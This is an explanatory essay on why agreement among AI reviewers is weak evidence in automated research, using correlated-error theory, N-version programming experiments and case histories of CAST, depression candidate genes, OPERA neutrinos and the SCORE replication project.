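# Grounding automated research in experiment rather than in agreement between AI models

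## How shared errors weaken agreement as evidence

Automated research is scientific work in which software, usually built around large language models, carries out steps that scientists used to do themselves. These steps form a research pipeline, which runs from hypothesis through experiment, analysis and writing to review and reuse by later studies. AI is now used at every stage. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes systems that generate plausible hypotheses, write code, analyse data and draft manuscripts. An AI scientist system combines these steps to take a study from idea to finished paper with little or no human work. One such system, The AI Scientist, is the subject of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots or staff run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones.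 An AI reviewer is a language model, often with tools, that writes a peer review of a paper or scores it.

People cannot read everything that such pipelines produce, so a laboratory might use AI models to check the work of other models. For example, it might accept a claim if ten AI reviewers all approve it. Model agreement means that several AI models, or several runs of one model, give the same verdict on a claim. This agreement is weaker evidence when the reviewers have correlated errors, meaning that two or more of them make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. In the extreme case, the reviewers have a shared blind spot, a class of errors that all of them miss, however many reviewers are added. A check is independent if the ways it can fail do not depend on the beliefs or methods of those who made the claim. If a model predicts the weight of a sample, a balance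 is an independent check on the prediction, but a second model with much the same training may not be.

### Jeannot's argument

In *The Industrialization of Research*, an essay published in June 2026, Emmanuel Jeannot of the French computing institute Inria likens the automation of research to the move from craft workshops to factories. In the craft model, one researcher sees a question through from start to finish, whereas in the pipeline model software agents carry out the separate steps and people supervise. His main example is the Genesis Mission, a programme announced by the US Department of Energy in late 2025 that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years.

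Jeannot argues that science corrects itself because the people who produce results and the people who check them are largely independent, with different equipment, training and incentives. A pipeline that uses one family of models throughout removes that independence at every stage. For example, a model that wrongly treats a solvent as inert might propose an experiment that relies on it, attribute the odd readings to noise, write the paper accordingly and then, as reviewer, find nothing wrong. None of these four stages includes a check that could catch the error. Having another AI repeat the study produces only what Jeannot calls "an echo" if that AI has the same underlying architecture.

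Developers also train new models on the published literature, so when nobody catches a flawed result, the next generation of models learns it as fact, and it shapes the hypotheses and experiments they propose. Jeannot expects the volume of output to make this worse, since people will be able to repeat only a fraction of it. He foresees a literature that AI writes, reviews, accepts and cites.

The essay presents an argument but no measurements. Jeannot describes how errors could return through training data but gives no case in which they did. He also assumes that errors in human science are largely uncorrelated, which is generous given its history. He counts freedom from confirmation bias and "disciplinary blind spots" among the advantages of AI, which is in tension with his concern about shared errors, though both could be true. A model that has read every discipline may lack the prejudices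 of any one of them and still share a different set of errors with all its copies. In that case, people and models together might miss less than either would alone. Despite these doubts, his main argument holds, because it requires only that the models checking a claim tend to make the same mistakes as the model that produced it.

### Twenty-seven programs

Jeannot worries about judges that are nearly identical. An older software engineering experiment suggests that errors can coincide even among sources that have much less in common.

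In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them give. Airbus took a similar approach in the wing-flap controls of its A310, which used two separately written programs and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Voting is expected to make a system very reliable because programs written independently are assumed to fail independently, in which case two of them would almost never fail on the same input.

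In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other but could consult any books. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not weed out faults that many programs shared. All twenty-seven programs then ran on the same one million random inputs. A twenty-eighth program, which had already passed several million test cases, supplied the right answers, and a program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from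 those answers.

Twenty-three of the twenty-seven programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, calculates that the programs' individual failure rates would produce about 127 such inputs if there were no correlation. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that the two researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the coincidences did not come from students taking the same course.

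Roughly half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. The programmers had not copied one another, but people with an ordinary education made mistakes on the same few hard parts of the problem.

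Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little working experience, and they were careful not to overgeneralize. They concluded that voting can be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method still disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

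Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and programs by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

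Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority output, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which had failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Any two correct programs could outvote it. Voting removed errors that programs made individually, but not the ones they shared. Most groups of three had no failures left, but those that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average and 419 at worst, nearly all because of the shared mistake.

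In both experiments, the researchers could see the shared failures only because they had a reference program to compare with. Knight and Leveson point out that in two earlier studies of the method, the experimenters counted an output as correct whenever both versions gave it, so they could not have detected a fault that led both versions to the same wrong output. An AI pipeline that accepts whatever its reviewers agree on likewise cannot detect the errors they share.

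### What a majority needs

The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives a mathematical basis for the belief that many judges are better than one. It applies to a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two conditions. All members must have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and whether one member is right must be statistically independent of whether the others are. The majority then becomes more reliable with every two members added, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

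Voters who never meet can still lack independence, because relying on the same misleading witness, the same concepts or the same method will push their votes in the same direction. Knight and Leveson's students are a fair example of this.

Theorists can preserve the independence condition by considering only cases in which the shared influences are the same, because the votes are then no longer correlated. But the other condition, that each voter is right more often than wrong, fails in cases where the shared evidence misleads. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The same applies to a panel of reviewers judging a claim in their shared blind spot.

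### The effective number of reviewers

A simple formula shows how much a group loses to correlation. Suppose that n reviewers each score a paper, that their errors all have the same variance (the usual measure of spread), and that the errors of any two have correlation r. Here r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The error of the average score then has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single reviewer. For m reviewers with unrelated errors it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

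m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When reviewers' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), n reviewers count as n independent ones. When r = 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 independent ones, ten as 1.8 and a hundred as 1.98. The total never exceeds 2, because it approaches 1/r as n grows.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reports a similar result for information sources in general. A set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the upper limits on that number "tend to be remarkably low". A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading models from different companies.

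Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number summarises how much independent information a group holds but does not predict how often its majority will be right. Two groups can have the same average correlation and fail in different ways. In one, the shared errors may be spread thinly over many items, while in the other every reviewer misses the same few. Those few items are the main concern for a pipeline that builds on its own results, and measuring their effect requires a different calculation.

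### Ten reviewers and one test

In a hypothetical stream of claims, half are true. Reviewers approve every true claim, which is a generous assumption. They also all approve a tenth of the false claims, because they share a blind spot. Each reviewer misses 30% of the remaining false claims, independently of the others.

The false pass rate is the probability that a false claim passes a given check. For one reviewer, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. Of 200 claims, the 100 sound ones all pass, and so do 37 of the 100 false ones. A claim approved by one reviewer therefore has a 100/137, or 73%, chance of being sound.

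If ten reviewers all approve, the 0.3 for ordinary errors becomes 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. The blind spot is unchanged, so the false pass rate is still 10%. Confidence in the claim is therefore 100/110, or 91%, and would be the same with a thousand reviewers.

Suppose a separate test, such as a measurement, passes 5% of false claims, both inside and outside the blind spot. Adding this test lets through only 5% of the surviving false claims, or 0.5% of all false claims, and raises confidence to 99.5%.

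| Checks that the claim has passed | Share of false claims that pass | Confidence that the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| One reviewer | 37% | 73% |
| Three reviewers | 12.4% | 89% |
| Ten reviewers | 10.0% | 91% |
| The test alone | 5% | 95% |
| One reviewer and the test | 1.9% | 98% |
| Ten reviewers and the test | 0.5% | 99.5% |

On these numbers, the test alone does better than any number of reviewers, and one reviewer plus the test provides most of the benefit of ten reviewers plus the test. Someone who assumed the ten reviewers were fully independent, each with a false pass rate of 37%, would expect about one approved claim in 21,000 to be false, when the true figure is one in eleven.

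The example also supports the warning about the effective number. Among the false claims, the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is only 0.19, which makes ten reviewers equivalent to 3.7 with unrelated errors. If 3.7 such reviewers each missed 37% of false claims, all of them would miss about 2.5%, but the actual share is four times that. Even when the average correlation is fairly low, there can be a share of false claims that every reviewer misses, however many are added.

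These figures depend on the share of false claims that fall in the blind spot, and the tenth used here is invented. If the share were only one in a hundred, ten approvals would give 99% confidence and the case for a further test would be much weaker. The reviewers cannot measure their own blind spot, because the claims inside it look sound to all of them. Measuring it requires testing approved claims in a different way and counting how many fail. The starting share of true claims matters too. A system that generates hypotheses easily may well generate worse ones. If only a tenth are true, and the blind spot is still a tenth, ten approvals leave confidence at 53%, and adding the further test raises it to 96%.

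Confidence of 91% in each claim becomes a problem when later work builds on many claims. If a result depends on twenty claims that ten reviewers have approved without tests, the chance that all twenty are sound is 0.909 to the twentieth power, or about 15%. If every claim has also passed the test, the chance is about 90%.

That calculation assumes that the claims fail independently, but shared errors can make them fail together. If false claims cluster, for example because several rest on the same wrong belief about a solvent, the chance that all twenty are sound is higher than 15%. If the claims are either all true or all false, that chance is 91%, but one failure then means that the other nineteen are false too. So 15% is the low end of a range, and a real project's place in that range depends on how its claims are related, which the calculation doesn't measure.

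### What counts as a separate test

Scientists have three standard ways of checking a finished study, which people confuse in everyday usage. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* and the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* distinguish them by which parts of the study stay the same. A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the original data. A robustness check analyses the original data in other reasonable ways. A replication tests the same claim on newly collected data.

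A reproduction catches calculation errors and reported numbers that the code never produced, but it cannot reveal that the data were bad. It requires the study's workflow records (the code, logs and intermediate results), not just the finished paper. A robustness check can expose a finding that depends on one convenient choice of method, but if the model that made that choice also picks the alternatives, the check is limited to methods that model rates as reasonable.

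Replication is the only one of the three that tests the claim against new evidence, so it comes closest to the separate test in the example. Its false pass rate may still be higher than 5%, because a second team can collect fresh data with the same badly calibrated instrument, or an AI system can repeat a simulation that leaves out the same piece of physics, and reproduce the original error. Suppose the test in the example passes half of the claims in the reviewers' blind spot instead of 5%. Confidence in a claim after ten approvals and the test is then 95%, and a result that rests on twenty such claims is sound about 38% of the time.

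## Three episodes in which experts agreed and an experiment decided

Scientists had shared blind spots long before AI models began reviewing research. Three episodes, from medicine, genetics and physics, have unusually full records of what most experts believed, what they had checked and which measurement settled the matter. Most experts were wrong in the first two, but in the third they were right and the experiment that contradicted them was flawed, which shows why experimental results also need to be checked.

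### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats effectively, so it seemed that patients who took them would live longer. According to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*, clinicians in the 1980s were optimistic that such drugs could prevent sudden death.

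In this reasoning the extra beats are a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or cheaper. A portable recorder can count a patient's extra beats in a day, while a comparison of death rates takes hundreds of patients and many months. But a surrogate can predict death well and still be a poor guide to treatment. If the extra beats are only a sign of damaged heart muscle, suppressing them leaves the damage in place. The drug may also affect the heart in ways that don't change the beat count. Researchers can safely judge a drug by a surrogate only if the surrogate captures the drug's whole effect on survival, and they cannot establish that by observing untreated patients.

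Reviewers of the papers behind this practice had little to object to, because the beats did predict death and the drugs did suppress the beats. Most of the field wrongly inferred from these two facts that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Some researchers tried to test this inference in the 1970s and 1980s, but their studies were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki Journal Club.

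One small trial shows how a surrogate can hide harm. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47 others. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still assess had severe rhythm disturbances, against 13 of 34 on placebo, and they concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug. But by then nine lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo, and the rhythm results could not include patients who had died. The researchers noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival. They ran it in 1980 but published it only in 1993, too late for it to serve as a warning.

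The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran at 27 clinical centres from June 1987, settled the question. According to its registry record, which Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reproduces, doctors began with an unusual first stage in which they gave patients the drugs openly and kept in the trial only those who responded. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which. The comparison therefore included only patients for whom the treatment appeared to work, so if suppressing the beats saved lives, the benefit should have shown in this group.

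In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial's abstract, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, breaks the deaths down by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
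|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Of the 37 extra deaths, 27 were from arrhythmia, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent. If the drugs had no effect on arrhythmic deaths, a gap this large in those deaths would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand.

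Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. A doctor with twenty such patients would expect about 1.7 deaths in ten months on the drugs and 0.7 without them, and one extra death would not stand out because heart attack survivors sometimes die anyway. The placebo patients in CAST had a one-year death rate of 3.9%, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) calls low by the standard of earlier studies. Comparing treated patients with those in the earlier studies would therefore have made the drugs look less harmful than they were. Only patients chosen in the same way and randomly assigned to placebo gave a fair comparison.

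The investigators went on testing a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part of the trial in August 1991, again because of excess deaths. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

CAST then became the basis of a new consensus, parts of which nobody had tested either. Experts can agree to apply a trial's result well beyond the patients it studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in the trial, but argues that doctors went too far in applying the result to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle or stable coronary disease, whom CAST had not enrolled. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* makes the same criticism of treatment guidelines. Neither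 paper's argument shows that the drug is safe for those patients, and after CAST doctors have good reason to be cautious.

Surrogates remain a problem in cardiology. Doctors can now treat dangerous heart rhythms by passing a thin tube called a catheter into the heart and destroying the small areas of tissue that cause them. A meta-analysis, *Early catheter ablation vs. antiarrhythmic drugs in treatment-naïve ischaemic ventricular tachyarrhythmias*, notes that although this procedure reduces the burden of arrhythmia, trials have not shown that patients live longer. The case is milder than CAST because the procedure may improve patients' lives without lengthening them, but a count of arrhythmias would again give the wrong answer about survival.

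### Genes for depression

Nobody had run an adequate trial of the heart drugs before CAST. By contrast, researchers who linked particular genes to depression had hundreds of studies with real data, many of which appeared to confirm one another.

Twin studies attribute about 37% of the variation in depression risk to genes. In the 1990s researchers could afford to read only a few stretches of DNA per person, so they picked "candidate genes" that seemed likely on biological grounds to play a part. The most popular was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that common antidepressants act on. A stretch of DNA near this gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long form. Early studies linked this variation to depression, but later ones gave mixed results.

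After these mixed results, Caspi and colleagues proposed in 2003 that the short form matters mainly for people who have been through stressful events. Their paper had been cited more than 8,000 times by July 2018. Other researchers suggested that a different variant in the same gene was responsible. Both ideas were reasonable, but they were new hypotheses about the same gene, and researchers could instead have taken the failed replications as a sign that the link was false. *Major Depressive Disorder* reports that more than 1,500 studies have examined over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results.

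In 2019 Richard Border and his colleagues published a much larger test, described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019). They took the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression studies between 1991 and 2016 and looked for their effects in data on 621,214 people. They registered their plan publicly before running the main analyses, so they could not choose a method after seeing which one gave a result. For 16 of the genes, earlier work had concentrated on a single variant, and the team tested each of these variants against up to eight measures of depression.

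They ran 123 tests for a direct effect and found one, a variant that changed the score for current symptoms by less than 2%. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 0.4 such findings. They also ran 512 tests of whether a variant's effect depended on trauma or hardship and found nothing, although chance alone would produce between one and two findings. For 5-HTTLPR and childhood abuse, the combination at the centre of the stress hypothesis, the estimated interaction was close to zero. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, showed an association in only one of the two large samples.

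Defenders of the older studies argued that large surveys measure depression and stress crudely, whereas small studies interview people carefully. Border and colleagues tested this by simulation. They found that even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records had been assigned at random, their sample would almost certainly have revealed effects of the size that small studies can detect. In the same data, childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66, so the measures were good enough to pick up a real cause or something close to one. One weakness is that the team had to infer each person's form of 5-HTTLPR from neighbouring DNA, but this method was right at least 92% of the time in checks, and random errors of that size would not hide a large effect.

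Matthew Keller, the senior author, stressed that depression is still heritable. Many variants influence it, each with a tiny effect, which explains how so many studies could have been wrong at once.

The strongest variant in the largest genetic search at that time raises the odds of depression by about 4.4% per copy. A study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Yet in a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 on how candidate genes interact with the environment, the median sample was 345 people. With 345 people, the chance of detecting this variant falls to about 6%, barely above the 5% expected when there is no effect. A study this small can reach significance only if it overestimates the effect at least sevenfold, and about a fifth of its significant results would point in the wrong direction. Interactions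 usually take more people to detect than direct effects, so these studies probably had an even lower chance of detecting them.

If an effect did not exist, small samples alone would make only about one study in twenty significant, which isn't enough to build a literature. Flexible analysis raises that share, because a researcher can try several definitions of depression, kinds of stress and subgroups, and report whichever gives a result. With ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant is 40%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

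Selective publication further inflates the share of positive results. Imagine 100 teams studying a gene that has no effect. Each tries ten analyses, and 40 teams find an apparent effect. All 40 publish, as do a quarter of the 60 that find nothing. Of the resulting 55 papers, 40 (73%) report that the gene matters. If each team had run one planned analysis instead, about five would have found an apparent effect, and at the same publication rates only about 17% of the papers would have been positive.

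In the review of 103 studies, 96% of the first reports of an interaction were significant, but only 27% of the attempts to replicate one were. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones, as one would expect if the successes were mostly luck.

The teams worked in different places with different patients, so their chance errors were independent. The published results agreed anyway because researchers and journals kept the errors that looked like discoveries and dropped many of the results that would have contradicted them. A reviewer of one of these papers could not see the unpublished results or the analyses that the team had tried and dropped. Counting papers for and against a gene would make a reader more confident with every new study, whether the reader was a person or an AI system trained on the literature.

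Border and colleagues ran a replication with enough people to make a failure informative, and its outcome did not depend on selective publication. It was not strictly an experiment, since they did not assign genes or stress to anyone. An earlier collaboration had already pooled data from 38,802 people and found no support for the claim about stress and 5-HTTLPR, and a panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health had advised researchers to abandon candidate-gene studies of this sort.

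### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

The third episode began with an experiment whose result almost no physicist believed. OPERA, a detector in the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy, recorded neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost without interacting, from a beam produced at CERN, the European physics laboratory 730 km away. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos arrived sooner than light would have. A statement carried by SpaceRef's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* gave their speed as 20 parts per million above that of light, based on more than 15,000 neutrino events. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance, so the neutrinos' lead was about 50 to 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

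The team had taken great care over the timing. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), whose final version includes the later corrections, describes how surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the satellite receivers that linked the clocks at the two sites, and its German counterpart checked the link separately. At Gran Sasso, a time signal travelled from the surface to the detector's master clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre, which delayed it by about 41 microseconds. The team measured that delay in 2006 by sending signals both ways through fibres and in 2007 by carrying an atomic clock between the two ends, and got the same result both times.

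Physicists nevertheless had strong reasons to doubt the result. No test of relativity in a century had suggested that a particle could outrun light. Detectors on Earth had caught neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987, and the arrival times showed that the neutrinos' speed differed from that of light by less than two parts per billion, about a ten-thousandth of the difference OPERA reported. Those neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, so the observation did not strictly rule out the new result. An earlier American experiment, MINOS, had measured a speed 51 parts per million above that of light, but with an uncertainty of 29 parts per million, so its result was also consistent with light speed.

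The doubters did not know where the fault was. *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011), an outside paper, questioned the statistics. This suspicion was sensible because CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, far longer than the effect in question. Nobody could tell when in a burst a given neutrino had set off, so the team had to compare the overall shape of the bursts with the overall pattern of arrivals.

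To deal with this problem, CERN sent a special beam between 22 October and 6 November 2011, in pulses only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. Twenty usable events were enough to show the same early arrival. The replication used new data, a new beam and a simpler analysis, and it made the result look stronger, but the time signal still reached the detector through the same fibre.

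In December the team measured the delay in that fibre again and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to an improperly connected optical cable. Too little light reached the device that converted the optical pulse into an electrical one, so the device responded late. This put the underground clock 73 nanoseconds behind, and every neutrino seemed to arrive that much too early. When the team reconnected the cable, the delay returned to its old value.

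They found a second fault. The master clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made neutrinos seem to arrive later than they did, by up to 74 nanoseconds depending on when in each 0.6-second cycle they arrived. In February, before anyone had worked out the combined effect, *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (Physics Today, 2012) reported the announcement that one possible fault would increase the anomaly and the other would reduce it.

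LVD, another detector about 160 metres away with its own timing, provided evidence that the cable found loose in December 2011 had already been loose when the neutrino data came in. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross both detectors. The difference between the times that OPERA and LVD recorded for them jumped by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. So the fault had been present throughout the measurement, but it began after the two careful calibrations, which had agreed because both were correct when the team made them. The muon records had been accumulating the whole time, and comparing them in 2009 might have exposed the problem before the team announced its result.

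After corrections for both faults, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic one of about 8, so their speed was consistent with that of light. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues had meanwhile timed the same beam with a separate detector at Gran Sasso (*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, 2012). In June 2012, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012) announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured speeds consistent with that of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reports a further OPERA measurement from dedicated 2012 data. All four detectors relied on CERN for the neutrinos' departure time, so their agreement could not have exposed a fault there, but it did rule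 out a fault in any one detector's clock as the explanation.

### When a theory has passed more tests than the experiment

OPERA supports a serious objection to relying on experiments. Experiments also go wrong, sometimes in ways that careful people miss for years, and a group's agreement on a theory can be better evidence than a new measurement. Anyone who always trusted data over opinion would have accepted in 2011 that neutrinos travel faster than light.

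A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why the physicists were right to doubt the result. Suppose a physicist puts the chance that neutrinos really travel this fast at one in a million, and the chance that a new and complicated timing experiment hides a fault of this size at one in a hundred. When the neutrinos arrive early, a fault is 10,000 times more likely to be the cause than a real effect. If errors in the statistics made up half of the one-in-a-hundred chance, ruling them out with the short-pulse test lowers the odds only to 5,000 to one.

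A separate laboratory with its own beam and clocks could change the odds much more. Suppose it too has one chance in a hundred of wrongly finding the neutrinos early. If it gets the same result, the odds in favour of a fault drop from 10,000 to one to 100 to one. The same result from a third laboratory would make the odds even, and from a fourth would make them 100 to one in favour of the neutrinos being faster than light. So experiments can overturn a very strong consensus, but it takes several that don't share the parts that might be faulty.

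The physicists' agreement was worth more than the cardiologists' because relativity had already passed many experiments that could have contradicted it. Cardiologists in the 1980s were also confident, but nobody had run a trial large enough to contradict their belief about heart drugs. Researchers had tested the belief about depression genes in a great many studies, but most were too small for a negative result to count, and researchers explained away the negative results they did get. A consensus deserves weight mainly for passing tests it could have failed, and the number of people who hold it adds little.

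Even a well-founded consensus has limited uses. Physicists could tell from relativity that something was wrong with the measurement, but not that the clock was faulty. A general rule of rejecting data that contradict expert belief would have given the right answer about neutrinos, but it would also have rejected the results of CAST. The OPERA team took an approach that would have led to the truth whichever side was wrong. They announced the anomaly, asked others to measure it independently and kept checking their own equipment one part at a time.

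### How independent human reviewers are

Jeannot relies on the claim that the people who produce results in human science and the people who check them are largely independent. These episodes show that the claim is false in its strong form. Cardiologists in different hospitals made the same inference from the same two facts. Geneticists worked with samples too small for the effects they sought, and their journals preferred the same kind of result. Everyone who analysed OPERA's data before December 2011 depended on the same calibration from 2007.

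Tests of peer review also show that reviewers miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews several trials in which researchers planted errors in a manuscript. In one, 68% of 203 reviewers failed to notice that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors.

If reviewers drawn from the group in which 68% missed the flaw judge the paper separately and then vote, the majority misses it 76% of the time on a panel of three and 90% of the time on a panel of eleven. Larger panels do worse because most reviewers are wrong about this particular flaw, and the jury theorem implies that adding voters then makes the majority less accurate.

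But 32% did notice the flaw. An editor who follows up every objection, even one raised by a single reviewer, would learn of it 69% of the time with three reviewers and almost 99% of the time with eleven. So the weakness was common but not universal, and adding reviewers would help. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites studies that find low agreement between human reviewers in general. Low agreement means that one reviewer may catch what another misses, though people usually treat it as a defect of peer review, and some of the disagreement is surely noise.

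The historical consensus was likewise never complete. Critics of genetic association studies had warned about false positives since the 1990s, and the institute behind CAST paid for a placebo-controlled trial of survival when many doctors thought they already knew the answer. It took new evidence to settle these doubts. Human science had people with the freedom and money to gather it, and detectors and patient records that did not belong to the group making the claim. A weaker version of Jeannot's claim therefore survives. Human experts often share beliefs and methods, but they don't all share one instrument, one employer or one reason to want a result, and eventually someone measures the thing differently.

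Three chosen episodes cannot show how often expert agreement fails. People remember CAST and the depression genes because the experts turned out to be wrong, and OPERA because for a few months it seemed that established physics might be wrong. The many expert beliefs that later tests confirmed don't attract the same attention. Estimating how often published findings fail requires repeating studies that were not selected for their outcomes.

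## The SCORE project: predicting results against repeating studies

The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) produced such an estimate for the social and behavioural sciences. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work, which began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and released their main results in April 2026.

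According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who had the idea for the project, wanted a kind of credit score for science, in which AI systems would estimate how far to trust a paper. The researchers originally needed replications to train and test those systems. SCORE therefore makes it possible to compare predicting a study's outcome with running the study again, within one body of research.

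### Repeating 164 studies

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues describe replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. They drew 1,500 eligible papers at random but could repeat only about one in nine, because each replication needed a willing team, money and a workable method. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

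New data gave a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55%. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts once, the share is 49%. The new effect was significant but in the opposite direction in about a tenth of papers, and the rest showed no clear effect. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two variables have in common, so the typical effect shrank from about 6% of the variation to 1%.

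Some of that fall would occur even if all the original research had been done honestly and carefully. SCORE repeated only positive results, and a study is more likely to come out positive if chance has exaggerated its effect. Large replications can also miss small effects. With the median sample of 545, a replication would detect a correlation of 0.25 nearly every time, but one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some of the claims that failed to replicate are probably true, but with much smaller effects than the papers reported.

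Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria of success, including significance in the original direction, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. Under the most lenient criterion, a claim passes if the combined effect from the original study and the replication differs from zero. Every original result was positive, so each claim starts with evidence in its favour. The strictest criterion requires the original effect size to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a claim fails if its effect is real but far smaller than published.

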